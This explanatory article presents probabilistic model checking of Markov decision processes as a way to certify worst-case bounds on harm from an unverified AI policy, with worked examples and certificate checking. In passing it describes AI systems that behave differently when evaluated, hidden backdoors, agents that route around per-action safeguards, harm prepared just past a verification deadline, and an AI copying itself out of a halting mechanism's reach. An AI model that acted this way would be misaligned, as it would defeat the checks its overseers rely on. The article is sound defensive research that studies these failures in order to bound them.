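# Worst-case bounded reachability as a safety certificate for an unverified AI policy

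## What does it mean to bound harm over every choice an AI might make?

A worst-case safety certificate is a proof that, whichever available actions a system takes, its probability of reaching a harmful state within a fixed number of steps is at most a stated value. The technique behind it is probabilistic model checking, in which a program calculates probabilities from a mathematical model of a system rather than estimating them from trial runs. Older applications include wireless protocols and networks of components that sometimes fail. Researchers have since applied the technique to AI systems, in which a *policy* makes the decisions. A policy is the rule, often encoded in a large neural network, that determines the system's next action.

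People may want to deploy an AI policy that nobody can verify. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) argues that the usual grounds for trusting an AI agent, such as alignment training, interpretability research and reading the model's written reasoning, each rest on some property of the model that nobody can formally verify.

Testing can find failures, but it can't show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. It also warns that test results may not hold once the world changes. A million safe test miles suggest that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate may stop holding if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Some models can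 also now tell an evaluation from a real deployment and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an expert report that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

Formal methods have not yet filled the gap. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on large language models, and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. The most mature approach, monitoring the agent while it runs, gives guarantees only for single steps or short stretches. Their main search took ten days in May 2026 and may well have missed a paper or two, but it is less likely to have missed a working solution.

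### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed-safe AI, a stronger standard than testing, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Even a flawless proof guarantees little if the world model is bad, so they also require the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

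*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and the next few levels are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated tools that search for inputs that make the system fail. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. At level 8, the user can stop the verifier after a finite time and know how much remains uncovered. Level 9 gives a *sound bound* on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability is no higher than that bound. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

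A worst-case certificate belongs at level 9. A sound bound limits the true probability only from above, so if the bound is 0.3, the true probability could be 0.3, 0.01 or zero, but not 0.31.

The agenda has had mixed success since 2024. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities but notes that suitable world models remain hard to build. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the May 2026 plan of a British research programme that began from the same ideas. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to mathematical tooling because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. It also shifted its focus to societal resilience because timely international agreement on putting powerful AI behind a verified gatekeeper had come to look less likely. The programme still wants to support specifications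 that include an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, though Ammann's version measures that probability relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

In the formal appendix of the original framework, the verifier is an algorithm that takes a policy and a world model as inputs. This is a problem if the policy is a huge network that nobody can understand. One way to avoid needing the policy as an input is to calculate the probability of harm under the worst policy that could be used in its place. That probability is an upper bound for every policy that could be used, including the unverified one.

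Human behaviour is too complicated to model both accurately and interpretably, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and leave open which one occurs. The verifier must then establish safety for every behaviour in the set. A worst-case certificate treats the AI the same way, so the verifier must bound harm for every choice the AI might make.

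### A model with the choices left open

The world model in this case is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial on the subject, build one from these ingredients:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state;
- a finite set of actions, of which only some may be available in a given state;
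- for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states;
- labels that mark the properties of states, such as "harm".

In each step of an MDP, something first selects an action from those available in the current state. Chance then determines the next state, according to that action's probability distribution.

Take an AI system that works on a task with ordinary permissions and can ask for more. It starts in the state "normal".

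| State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| normal | work | stays in normal |
| normal | rush | harm with probability 0.2, off with probability 0.8 |
| normal | request access | elevated with probability 0.5, stays in normal with probability 0.5 |
| elevated | act | harm with probability 0.5, off with probability 0.5 |
| elevated | release | back to normal |

"Off" means that the run has ended without harm. A system that enters "harm" or "off" stays there. (Forejt and colleagues require every state to have at least one available action, so each of these two states has a single action that leads back to itself.) The numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand.

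The table contains two kinds of uncertainty. The 0.2 beside "rush" is the probability that a rushed task ends in harm. But the table gives no probability that the AI will rush. This second kind of uncertainty is *nondeterminism*, a choice left open in the model without a probability. Its traditional uses, according to Forejt and colleagues, include representing components whose behaviour is unknown and parts of a system too complex to model efficiently. An unverified AI policy is a fair example of both.

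An open choice among three actions assigns no probabilities to them, not even one third each. Dalrymple and colleagues add a footnote to warn against confusing nondeterminism with probability in this way. If an analyst assumes that the AI picks uniformly at random among the available actions, the probability of harm within three steps is about 0.185. An AI that picks differently can more than double that probability, which the analyst would not learn from the 0.185 figure.

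The opposite mistake is less dangerous. An analyst who distrusts the 0.2 could replace that probability with an open choice between "harm" and "off" after rushing. In the worst case, rushing then always leads to harm. The resulting bound of 1 is useless, but it is still a valid upper bound, because choosing at random with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 is one of the ways to make that choice.

### Every way of choosing

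A *scheduler* is any rule that resolves every open choice in an MDP. Forejt and colleagues call it an adversary. Others call it a strategy, or use "policy" for both the rule and the actual AI. Formally, it is a function σ that takes a history, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions so far, and returns a probability distribution over the actions available in the current state, so it may randomise.

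Both freedoms matter for AI. A language-model agent typically keeps a transcript of what it has done, so it can behave differently the second time it visits a state. It also commonly samples its outputs at random. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for both by defining a policy as a map from past observations and actions to a distribution over the next action.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses a narrower definition, considering only rules that are deterministic and *memoryless*, meaning that the action depends only on the current state. This suits the small networks Gross studies, which receive only the current state, but assuming the same of an agent that nobody has examined would be a guess.

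Fixing a scheduler removes every open choice. What remains is the *induced Markov chain*, a purely probabilistic model in which harm has one definite probability. When the scheduler uses history, the states of this chain are the histories themselves. Let ρ be a history that ends in state s, and write δ(s, a)(s′) for the model's probability that action a leads from s to s′. The chain extends ρ by action a and next state s′ with probability

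σ(ρ)(a) · δ(s, a)(s′),

which is the chance that the scheduler picks a, times the chance that a then leads to s′.

Three policies for the AI in the table illustrate this over three steps. An AI that always works never causes harm. One that tosses a fair coin between working and rushing has a 0.1 chance of causing harm on each step it begins in "normal", and a 0.5 chance of still being there for the next, so its total probability of causing harm is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175. A third AI requests access once, acts if it gets it, and otherwise works from then on. It causes harm with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This policy needs memory, because after a refusal the AI is back in "normal", where it started, but now works instead of requesting access.

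Researchers use the same construction to check one particular policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that asks a language model for its action in every state it can reach, which leaves a Markov chain with no open choices. The result holds only for the policy that supplied those actions, so a retrained model needs a new check.

### The certificate

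Harm by a deadline is a *bounded reachability* property. The notation F≤k harm means that a run enters a harm state within k model steps. F is short for "future", and k is the *horizon*.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A horizon of k steps can match that period. The deadline also makes a low bound on harm possible, since even a tiny constant risk at every step approaches certainty as the run gets longer.

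Now write Prσ(F≤k harm) for the probability of that event, from the initial state, in the chain that scheduler σ induces. The worst case is

Pmax(F≤k harm) = sup Prσ(F≤k harm), taken over all schedulers σ.

The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that the probability of harm does not exceed under any scheduler. The definition uses it because a maximum may not exist. For example, suppose a state has one action for every positive whole number n, and action n leads to harm with probability 1 − 1/n. The supremum is 1, but no action leads to harm with probability 1. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) contains a similar case, in which the supremum for reaching a target within two steps is 1 and no scheduler attains it. If each state has finitely many actions, some scheduler attains the supremum, so Pmax is the probability of harm under that scheduler.

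The certificate is then a short statement:

*If Pmax(F≤k harm) ≤ p, every policy the model covers causes harm within k steps with probability at most p.*

Any policy that the model covers is a scheduler, and no scheduler exceeds the supremum, so the supremum bounds that policy's probability of causing harm. Model checkers use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) for such requirements. In PCTL, the requirement that harm occurs within k steps with probability at most p is written P≤p[F≤k harm]. Forejt and colleagues define this formula as true when the inequality holds under all schedulers, so it already applies to every policy the model covers.

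The premise contains no facts about the policy, such as its size, training or goals. An AI that behaves well in evaluations and badly afterwards is one of the possible schedulers, so the supremum already includes it. The certificate still holds if a developer retrains the model or replaces it with a competitor's.

The model covers an AI only if the MDP includes every action the AI can take and correctly represents the consequences of those actions. Otherwise, the AI is not among the schedulers and the inequality doesn't apply to it.

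Moon and Varshney apply the same reasoning without probabilities. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted type. For PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, they give a machine-checked proof that the software layer between the AI and the outside world emits only permitted effects, whatever the AI returns. Within its modelled boundary, the result amounts to a certificate with p = 0 and no deadline.

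Such a proof is plainly better than a number when it is available, as it is when software can block the dangerous action outright, such as an unauthorised network connection. But rushing in the example is a permitted action that sometimes goes wrong. An all-or-nothing analysis would show only that harm is possible, and the result would be the same if the 0.2 were one in a million.

Worst-case probabilities are also used in monitoring. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that uses an agent's actions and data accesses so far to compute a conservative upper bound on the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state. The uncertainty is about facts the monitor can only estimate, such as whether a document contains personal data, and the worst case is taken over joint probability distributions. A worst-case certificate instead takes the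 worst case over the AI's choices, and an analyst can compute it before the AI has acted.

For the AI in the table, starting in "normal" with a horizon of three steps, a short backward calculation gives Pmax(F≤3 harm) = 0.425. Some way of behaving reaches this probability, and none exceeds it. An operator who accepts a threshold of 0.45 therefore has a certificate for any AI whose situation the table describes, even if its supplier won't answer questions about it. At a threshold of 0.1, the operator has no certificate even for an AI that only ever works and never harms anyone, because the bound is 0.425 for every AI.

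## What do the maximum and the minimum probability each prove?

The lack of a certificate at a threshold of 0.1 doesn't show that the AI is unsafe. Perhaps some policies exceed 0.1 and others never cause harm. Or perhaps every policy exceeds it, in which case there is no point in shopping for a better AI. To tell these situations apart, the operator also needs the lowest probability of harm:

Pmin(F≤k harm) = inf Prσ(F≤k harm), taken over all schedulers σ.

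The infimum, or inf, is the largest number that the probability of harm never falls below, whatever the scheduler. In a finite MDP, some scheduler attains it, just as some scheduler attains the maximum, according to Katoen's lecture *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (2018). In the running example, Pmin is 0 because the AI can keep working.

Comparing both numbers with a harm threshold p gives one of three verdicts.

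| Comparison | What it proves | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pmax ≤ p | every policy the model covers meets the threshold | deploy any of them |
| Pmin > p | no policy the model covers meets it | change the system around the AI |
| Pmin ≤ p < Pmax | some policies meet it and others don't | get evidence about the policy, or change the system |

The running example can never receive the second verdict, because its Pmin is 0. Suppose instead that the AI's tools are faulty, so that every action in "normal" or "elevated" first has a 0.05 chance of causing immediate harm and otherwise has its usual result. The safest policy is still to work at every step, but over three steps it now causes harm with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143. Retraining the AI can't bring that probability below 0.1, so someone has to fix the tools.

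*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses the same idea to describe single states. It defines the "danger" of a state as the minimum probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. Although this definition has no deadline, the minimum is again the risk that remains even under the most careful policy possible.

The third verdict applies to the original example at a threshold of 0.1. An AI that always works passes because its probability of reaching the unsafe state is 0. An AI that requests access once and acts if access is granted fails because its probability is 0.25. Both are schedulers of the same MDP, so studying the table further won't show which one the operator has. The operator has to learn something about the policy itself, for instance by checking the Markov chain induced by the fixed policy, as *Verifying Memoryless Sequential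 Decision-making of Large Language Models* does.

A low Pmin shows that a safe policy exists, but it is no evidence that the unverified AI follows it. Kwiatkowska (2014), in *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM*, distinguishes two problems that the same optimal values solve. Verification checks whether a property holds under every strategy (her word for a scheduler), while synthesis finds one strategy under which it holds. A low Pmin solves the synthesis problem, and the calculation can produce the safe policy, which an operator could then deploy in place of the unverified one. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a clear trend towards building controllers this way, most visibly in robotics. In the running example, however, the safe policy stays in "normal" for ever, so it may not be very useful as a product.

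An analyst who is unsure whether the AI has some action can include it without making either of the first two verdicts wrong. An extra action can never lower Pmax or raise Pmin, so if Pmax is at most p, or Pmin is above p, with the action included, the same is true without it. The drawback is that more cases fall in the third row. Leaving out an action that the AI does have is worse, because it can make either verdict wrong.

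### The verdicts in PCTL

PCTL, the logic model checkers use for these requirements, also applies to Markov chains, which have no open choices. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, gave algorithms for extending it to systems that combine probability with nondeterminism. The formulas look the same in both settings, but their negations behave differently, which can cause serious mistakes.

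In a Markov chain, harm within k steps has a single probability, so if P≤p[F≤k harm] is false, that probability is above p. In an MDP, the formula is a claim about all schedulers. If it is false, the probability of harm is above p under at least one scheduler, but not necessarily under all of them.

Katoen describes the corresponding mistake for the opposite formula. In a Markov chain, P≤p[F≤k harm] is equivalent to ¬P>p[F≤k harm]. On an MDP they are not equivalent, because P>p[F≤k harm] means that the probability of harm within k steps exceeds p under *every* scheduler, and its negation means only that it does not under at least one. In the running example, P≤0.1[F≤3 harm] is false because of the AI that requests access and acts, and P>0.1[F≤3 harm] is also false because of the AI that always works. An engineer used to Markov chains might see the second result, conclude that harm has probability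 at most 0.1, and approve a system whose worst case is 0.425.

Jansen's *Model checking PCTL on MDPs* avoids the ambiguity by writing the quantifier into the formula, with A for all schedulers and E for some scheduler. Each combination of quantifier and probability bound then has its own test.

| Claim about an event's probability | Under every scheduler | Under some scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| at most p | Pmax ≤ p | Pmin ≤ p |
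| at least p | Pmin ≥ p | Pmax ≥ p |

Standard PCTL expresses the "every" column directly. For simple formulas, it can express the other column by negation. For example, Forejt and colleagues write "some scheduler reaches probability at least p" as ¬P<p[ψ], where ψ is the event. The formula means that not every scheduler keeps the probability of ψ below p.

In practice it is often easier to compute the probabilities themselves. The model checker PRISM accepts the query `Pmax=? [ F<=3 "harm" ]` and the matching query with `Pmin`. According to its manual page, *The P operator*, PRISM can also generate a strategy that achieves the optimal value. For the running example, one such strategy is to request access up to twice, act as soon as a request succeeds, and rush if both fail. This strategy can end in harm in three ways, with probabilities 0.25, 0.125 and 0.05, which sum to 0.425.

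A failed certificate therefore comes with a specific behaviour that the operator can look for or block. Security researchers have wanted this output. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an early study in which the open choices represented an attacker's possible moves, and the optimal policy was an attack that used an unexpected sequence of calls to a banking interface to help determine a customer's PIN.

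### When the event is one the operator wants

Some requirements concern good events, and the worst case is then the minimum. The simplest good event is the absence of harm. Write G≤k ¬harm for a run that stays out of harm for k steps, with G short for "globally". Under any one scheduler, a run either enters harm within k steps or it doesn't, so the two probabilities sum to 1. The scheduler that makes harm most likely must also make safety least likely:

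Pmin(G≤k ¬harm) = 1 − Pmax(F≤k harm).

In the running example, every AI avoids harm for three steps with probability at least 1 − 0.425 = 0.575. Certifying that the probability of harm is at most 0.45 is equivalent to certifying that the probability of safety is at least 0.55.

The maximum and minimum swap places in this equation, which is easy to get wrong. Somebody who uses a model checker to compute the *maximum* probability of staying safe will get 1, because an AI that always works never causes harm. That result is correct, but it gives no assurance about an AI that nobody has examined.

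Halting is a more interesting case. Suppose that an outside mechanism can stop the AI, and that every action in every running state leads to a halt with probability at least 0.3. After one step the AI is still running with probability at most 0.7. After two steps this is at most 0.7² = 0.49, and after three at most 0.7³ = 0.343. Therefore

Pmin(F≤3 halt) ≥ 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

The bound holds even if the steps are not independent. The AI may choose its second action based on how the first turned out, but the 0.3 applies after every possible history.

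The guarantee depends heavily on the word "every". If one action had no chance of a halt and left the AI where it was, the AI could take it forever, and Pmin would be 0. "Running" must also include every state except the halted one, even states in which the AI has already done harm. Suppose the first action leads to a halt with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a state in which the AI has copied itself somewhere the mechanism can't reach. The guaranteed probability of a halt is then 0.3, however many steps the operator waits. Even a sound bound on halting doesn't limit harm, since an AI can cause harm before it halts.

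Engineers used minimum probabilities this way long before anyone applied them to AI. FireWire, for example, is a standard for connecting multimedia equipment. When two devices on a FireWire bus both try to become the leader, each randomly chooses a short or a long delay before trying again. Kwiatkowska presents an analysis of the minimum probability that the devices settle on a leader by a given time. The model let some timing delays take any value the standard permits, so the guarantee covered every combination of those values.

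### Harm just after the deadline

With a horizon of one step, Pmax in the running example is 0.2, which the AI attains by rushing. An AI that requests access instead has probability 0 of causing harm within that step, but with probability 0.5 it ends in "elevated", where its next action can cause harm with probability 0.5. F≤1 harm doesn't distinguish this AI from one that chose to work.

A longer horizon helps, with Pmax rising to 0.35 at two steps and 0.425 at three. But every horizon has a last step, and an AI can use that step to prepare harm that happens later. This matters most for safeguards that check one action at a time. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which safeguards stopped 94% of the unsafe actions that tool-using agents attempted. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than one in twenty tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other ways to do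 unsafe things. The mechanism is unsurprising, but this is a single study that has not yet been replicated.

Looking a few steps ahead does not fully solve the problem either. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield, a mechanism outside the AI that restricts its actions. At each state, the shield checks which actions keep the chance of a violation over the next h steps below a limit. This check does not count risk the system has already taken, and the system may still reach a state where no action meets the limit. The shield then allows only actions close to the safest one available.

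Robot motion planning has a version of this problem. A robot moving fast towards a wall may already be unable to stop or turn in time, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. To avoid collisions, a planner must avoid these states too.

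The same repair works for a certificate. The analyst adds the dangerous states to the set that counts as harm and calculates Pmax for the larger set. In the running example, counting "elevated" as harm raises the one-step bound from 0.2 to 0.5. The new value is still a valid bound on actual harm, since any run that reaches actual harm also reaches the larger set, and it also bounds the chance that the AI reaches a dangerous state by the deadline.

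Which states to add depends on who is in control after the deadline. If the operator switches the AI off and revokes its access, "elevated" may be harmless, but a state in which the AI has scheduled a database deletion for tonight is not. If a trusted controller takes over, the robotics definition is about right, and the analyst should add the states from which even that controller can't prevent harm. "Elevated" isn't one of them, because the controller can release the access. If the same unverified AI stays in control, it may not take a safe way out even when one exists. The analyst should then judge each state by its maximum probability of later harm, and "elevated" belongs in the set.

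The first of these cases also requires a model that continues past the shutdown. A scheduled deletion is one of the future effects that Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to include, even if the AI is off when it happens.

Counting extra states as harm can raise the bound too far for a certificate. Over three steps, an AI that keeps requesting access reaches "elevated" with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so the bound rises from 0.425 to 0.875, and the operator with a threshold of 0.45 loses the certificate. The larger set is also unsuitable for the second verdict. If Pmin for that set is above p, every policy reaches the set with probability above p, but some policy might still avoid actual harm.

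A less drastic repair is to give each state at the deadline a score equal to the worst probability of harm that can follow from it, instead of treating it as harm outright. If the AI will have one more step, "normal" scores 0.2 and "elevated" scores 0.5. Requesting access then has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35, which equals the two-step bound. For an AI that keeps acting under the same rules after the deadline, scoring the final states is the same as extending the horizon. Scores are more useful when the rules change at the deadline. For example, a scheduled deletion that administrators catch nine times in ten can score 0.1 instead of 1.

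## How is the worst-case probability computed and checked?

Scoring the states at the deadline and working back one step gave the two-step bound of 0.35. Repeating the backward step gives the bound for any horizon. This method is *backward induction*, usually called step-bounded value iteration in the model-checking literature.

Write Vᵢ(s) for the highest probability of harm within i steps from state s. With no steps left, harm has either happened or it hasn't, so V₀ is 1 on harm states and 0 everywhere else. For larger i, harm states keep the value 1, and every other state gets

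Vᵢ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ δ(s, a)(s′) · Vᵢ₋₁(s′).

The sum is the average value of the next state if the AI takes action a. The maximum is this average for the most dangerous action available. After k rounds, the value of the initial state is Pmax(F≤k harm).

In the running example, "off" always has value 0. The middle columns below give the value of each action in "normal", and V(normal) is the largest of the three.

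| Steps left | work | rush | request access | V(normal) | V(elevated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.2 | 0.4625 | 0.4625 | 0.5 |

From two steps onwards, requesting access is the most dangerous action, so each new V(normal) is 0.25 plus half the previous one. That gives V(normal) = 0.5 − 0.3·2^−(k−1) for a horizon of k steps, which approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. Calculating the value for one horizon also gives the values for all shorter ones. An operator with a threshold of 0.45 can see from the table that the certificate holds for three steps but fails at four.

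### Why no scheduler does better

The recursion picks a single action for each state and number of steps left. A scheduler may also randomise and use the full history, but doing so cannot raise the worst-case probability.

Fix any scheduler σ. Let hᵢ(ρ) be the probability of harm within i more steps, given that the history so far is ρ, and let s be the last state of ρ. The claim is that hᵢ(ρ) ≤ Vᵢ(s). With i = 0 the two sides are equal, and in a harm state both are 1. Otherwise, suppose the claim holds for i − 1. Then

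hᵢ(ρ) = Σₐ σ(ρ)(a) Σₛ′ δ(s, a)(s′) · hᵢ₋₁(ρas′)
≤ Σₐ σ(ρ)(a) Σₛ′ δ(s, a)(s′) · Vᵢ₋₁(s′)
≤ Vᵢ(s).

The first inequality accounts for memory, because Vᵢ₋₁(s′) is the same whatever happened before s′. The second accounts for randomisation, because σ(ρ) only averages over the actions, and an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

A scheduler attains the bound by taking an action that achieves the maximum for each state and number of steps left. Forejt and colleagues build this scheduler during the calculation by storing the maximizing action each time.

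### A certificate that a small program can check

The proof needs very little from V. It uses the fact that no action's average next value exceeds the value of the current state, and any other numbers with this property would do as well. A certificate can therefore be a list of vectors x₀, x₁, …, xₖ, each with one number per state, that meets three conditions:

- x₀(s) ≥ V₀(s) for every state s;
- xᵢ is 1 on harm states, for every i;
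- for every other state s, every action a available there and every i from 1 to k, xᵢ(s) ≥ Σₛ′ δ(s, a)(s′) · xᵢ₋₁(s′).

The same induction then gives Pmax(F≤k harm) ≤ xₖ(initial state).

For the running example at three steps, a certificate might list the values 0, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.43 for "normal", and 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for "elevated". The last value for "normal" must be at least 0.35 for working, 0.2 for rushing and 0.425 for requesting access. Since 0.43 meets all three requirements, the certificate proves a bound of 0.43, which is enough for a threshold of 0.45. If the last value were 0.42 instead, the check on requesting access would fail.

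The checker multiplies, adds and compares, but doesn't search for the worst action. The vectors can come from any source, including a supplier's secret software or the AI under examination, because bad vectors either fail the check or prove a bound that is true but higher than necessary. However, the checker needs its own trustworthy copy of the MDP.

*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also uses one upper bound for each state and number of steps, along with lower bounds.

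Sometimes the same vector x works for every i. In the running example, let x be 0.5 on "normal" and "elevated", 1 on "harm" and 0 on "off". All the conditions hold, so harm has probability at most 0.5 over any horizon, including an infinite one. Such a vector is called a *fixed-point certificate*. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues developed these certificates for properties without a deadline. A fixed-point certificate is much shorter than k + 1 vectors, but it can't prove a bound below the infinite-horizon value, so it can't help an operator whose threshold is 0.45.

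The two kinds of certificate are closely related, because the list x₀ to xₖ is a single fixed-point certificate for a larger MDP whose states are pairs of an original state and a number of steps left. A model with 10,000 states and a horizon of 99 steps has a million such pairs. Chatterjee and colleagues report that their checker usually finishes within 30 seconds at about that size.

An operator may also want proof that the worst case is as bad as calculated. This proof reverses the inequalities, requiring that x₀ is at most V₀ and that xᵢ(s) is at most the average of xᵢ₋₁ for *at least one* action. If these conditions hold, Pmax is at least xₖ(initial state).

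Without a deadline, the reversed conditions prove nothing, because false values can satisfy them. Working leads from "normal" back to "normal", so if x(normal) is 1, the condition becomes 1 ≤ 1. This is true, so the conditions seem to show that harm is certain even for an AI that only works. Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out by giving each state a whole number that bounds its distance from the target, so that the certificate has to show progress towards the target. With a deadline, x₀(normal) has to be 0, which excludes the false value.

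### Long horizons

Backward induction makes k passes over the model and uses every transition once per pass, so its running time is proportional to k times the number of transitions. Each pass needs only the vector from the previous pass, so memory doesn't grow with k if only the final probability is required. Saving a certificate or a worst-case scheduler takes space for every step, though a checker can read the certificate two vectors at a time.

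These passes are fast. In one benchmark by Forejt and colleagues, 345 passes over a network protocol with 1.87 million states took 16.6 seconds on an old 2.53 GHz machine. At that rate, a one-year horizon for an AI that acts once a second, or about 31.5 million steps, would take roughly two and a half weeks.

Gauss–Seidel value iteration, a popular speed-up, can miscount steps because it overwrites each state's value immediately, and states updated later in the same pass use the new value. If the first pass in the running example updates "elevated" before "normal", requesting access appears to be worth 0.25 with one step left, although harm that way takes two steps. This error is on the safe side when computing a maximum probability of harm, but it could overstate a guaranteed minimum probability of halting.

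In theory, long horizons are hard. A horizon of a million takes only seven digits to write, so the number of passes can be exponential in the length of the input. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) considered the problem of deciding whether an optimal scheduler takes a particular action first, given an MDP, a target and a horizon written in binary. They proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and has no polynomial-time algorithm.

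A certificate depends on a slightly different question, whether Pmax is at most p. Balaji and colleagues left open the exact complexity of a similar threshold question for expected rewards. If the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model, backward induction answers both questions in polynomial time, so the hardness result matters only when the horizon is enormous compared with the model.

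A simpler certificate can sometimes cover even those. Suppose a vector y is 1 on harm states and at least 0 elsewhere, and no action from any other state raises the expected value of y by more than some small c. Then xᵢ(s) = y(s) + i·c meets the certificate's conditions outside the harm states for every i, and the probability of harm within k steps is at most y(initial state) + k·c. If every action has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, y can be 0 outside the harm states and c can be 10⁻⁹. The bound for the year of one-second steps is then about 0.032, from a single check of each action. This bound may be well above Pmax, however.

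### Too many states

The number of states is usually a worse problem than the horizon. Analysts usually write a program-like description with variables, and every combination of values that can occur becomes a state. Thirty independent yes-or-no variables, such as whether the AI holds a particular permission, give more than a billion states. Two vectors with one 8-byte number per state would then take about 17 gigabytes, not counting the transitions. This problem is usually called *state explosion*.

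Experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues give a rough idea of current limits. With 16 gigabytes of memory and a 15-minute time limit, they could usually produce certificates within a minute for models of up to 100,000 states, but they usually ran out of time on models with more than ten million.

One way to handle a deadline is to *unfold* it, which means adding a counter to the state and then solving a problem without a deadline. The added counter makes state explosion worse. Backward induction avoids this for step bounds, because the number of the current pass serves as the counter.

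But an operator may prefer to limit something other than steps, such as allowing 100 tool calls with any number of steps in between that don't count toward the limit. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, explain that analysts traditionally unfolded such budgets into the model, which can multiply the number of states by the size of the budget and often exhausts the computer's memory. They give three algorithms that avoid unfolding. One adapts ordinary value iteration. The other two simplify the model until every transition uses exactly one unit of the budget, then apply step-bounded value iteration.

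All three return the probability for every budget from zero up to the limit, so an operator could see how the worst-case probability grows with each extra tool call and then choose the budget. An AI can take any number of free steps before it uses the next unit of its budget, a difficulty that a step bound avoids.

### Knowing when to stop

With a horizon of k steps, the calculation finishes after k passes. Without a horizon, the values approach the right answer from below with repeated passes, so the program needs a rule for when they are close enough to stop. For years, the usual rule was to stop once a pass changed no value by more than a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶.

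This rule can stop the program far too early. For example, suppose each step from a state leads to harm with probability 10⁻⁷, to "off" with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise back to the same state. The probability of eventual harm is 0.5, but the first pass changes the value only from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is less than the tolerance, so the program stops and reports 10⁻⁷. That is the exact value for F≤1 harm (harm within one step), but it understates the probability of eventual harm by a factor of five million.

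*Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, by Baier, Klein and colleagues, gives an example of this mistake in real tools. For an MDP with 41 states, where the correct probability is 0.5, PRISM returned about 0.1943 and MRMC, another model checker, returned 0.

One remedy is *interval iteration*, which runs a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when the gap is small. But the upper sequence can get stuck. In the running example, working leads from "normal" back to "normal", so a starting value of 1 there never falls. Tools therefore first merge states that a scheduler can cycle among forever. Here "normal" and "elevated" become one state that can be left only by rushing or acting, and a single pass then gives the correct value of 0.5.

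That merging is wrong for a calculation with a deadline because it doesn't count the steps spent moving between the merged states. In the merged model, the AI can act with elevated access immediately, so the one-step value becomes 0.5 instead of 0.2.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) offers another remedy, which connects the two settings. It starts from the probability of reaching the target within k steps and bounds the probability of first reaching it later. Only runs that are still undecided after k steps can do so, so if one run in a thousand is undecided, the k-step answer is at most 0.001 too low.

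### Rounding

A deadline removes the stopping problem but not rounding error. Most model checkers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits and can't represent 0.1 or 0.2 exactly. The computer rounds each result to a nearby number it can represent, and by default it may round down, so a computed upper bound can end up slightly below the true probability.

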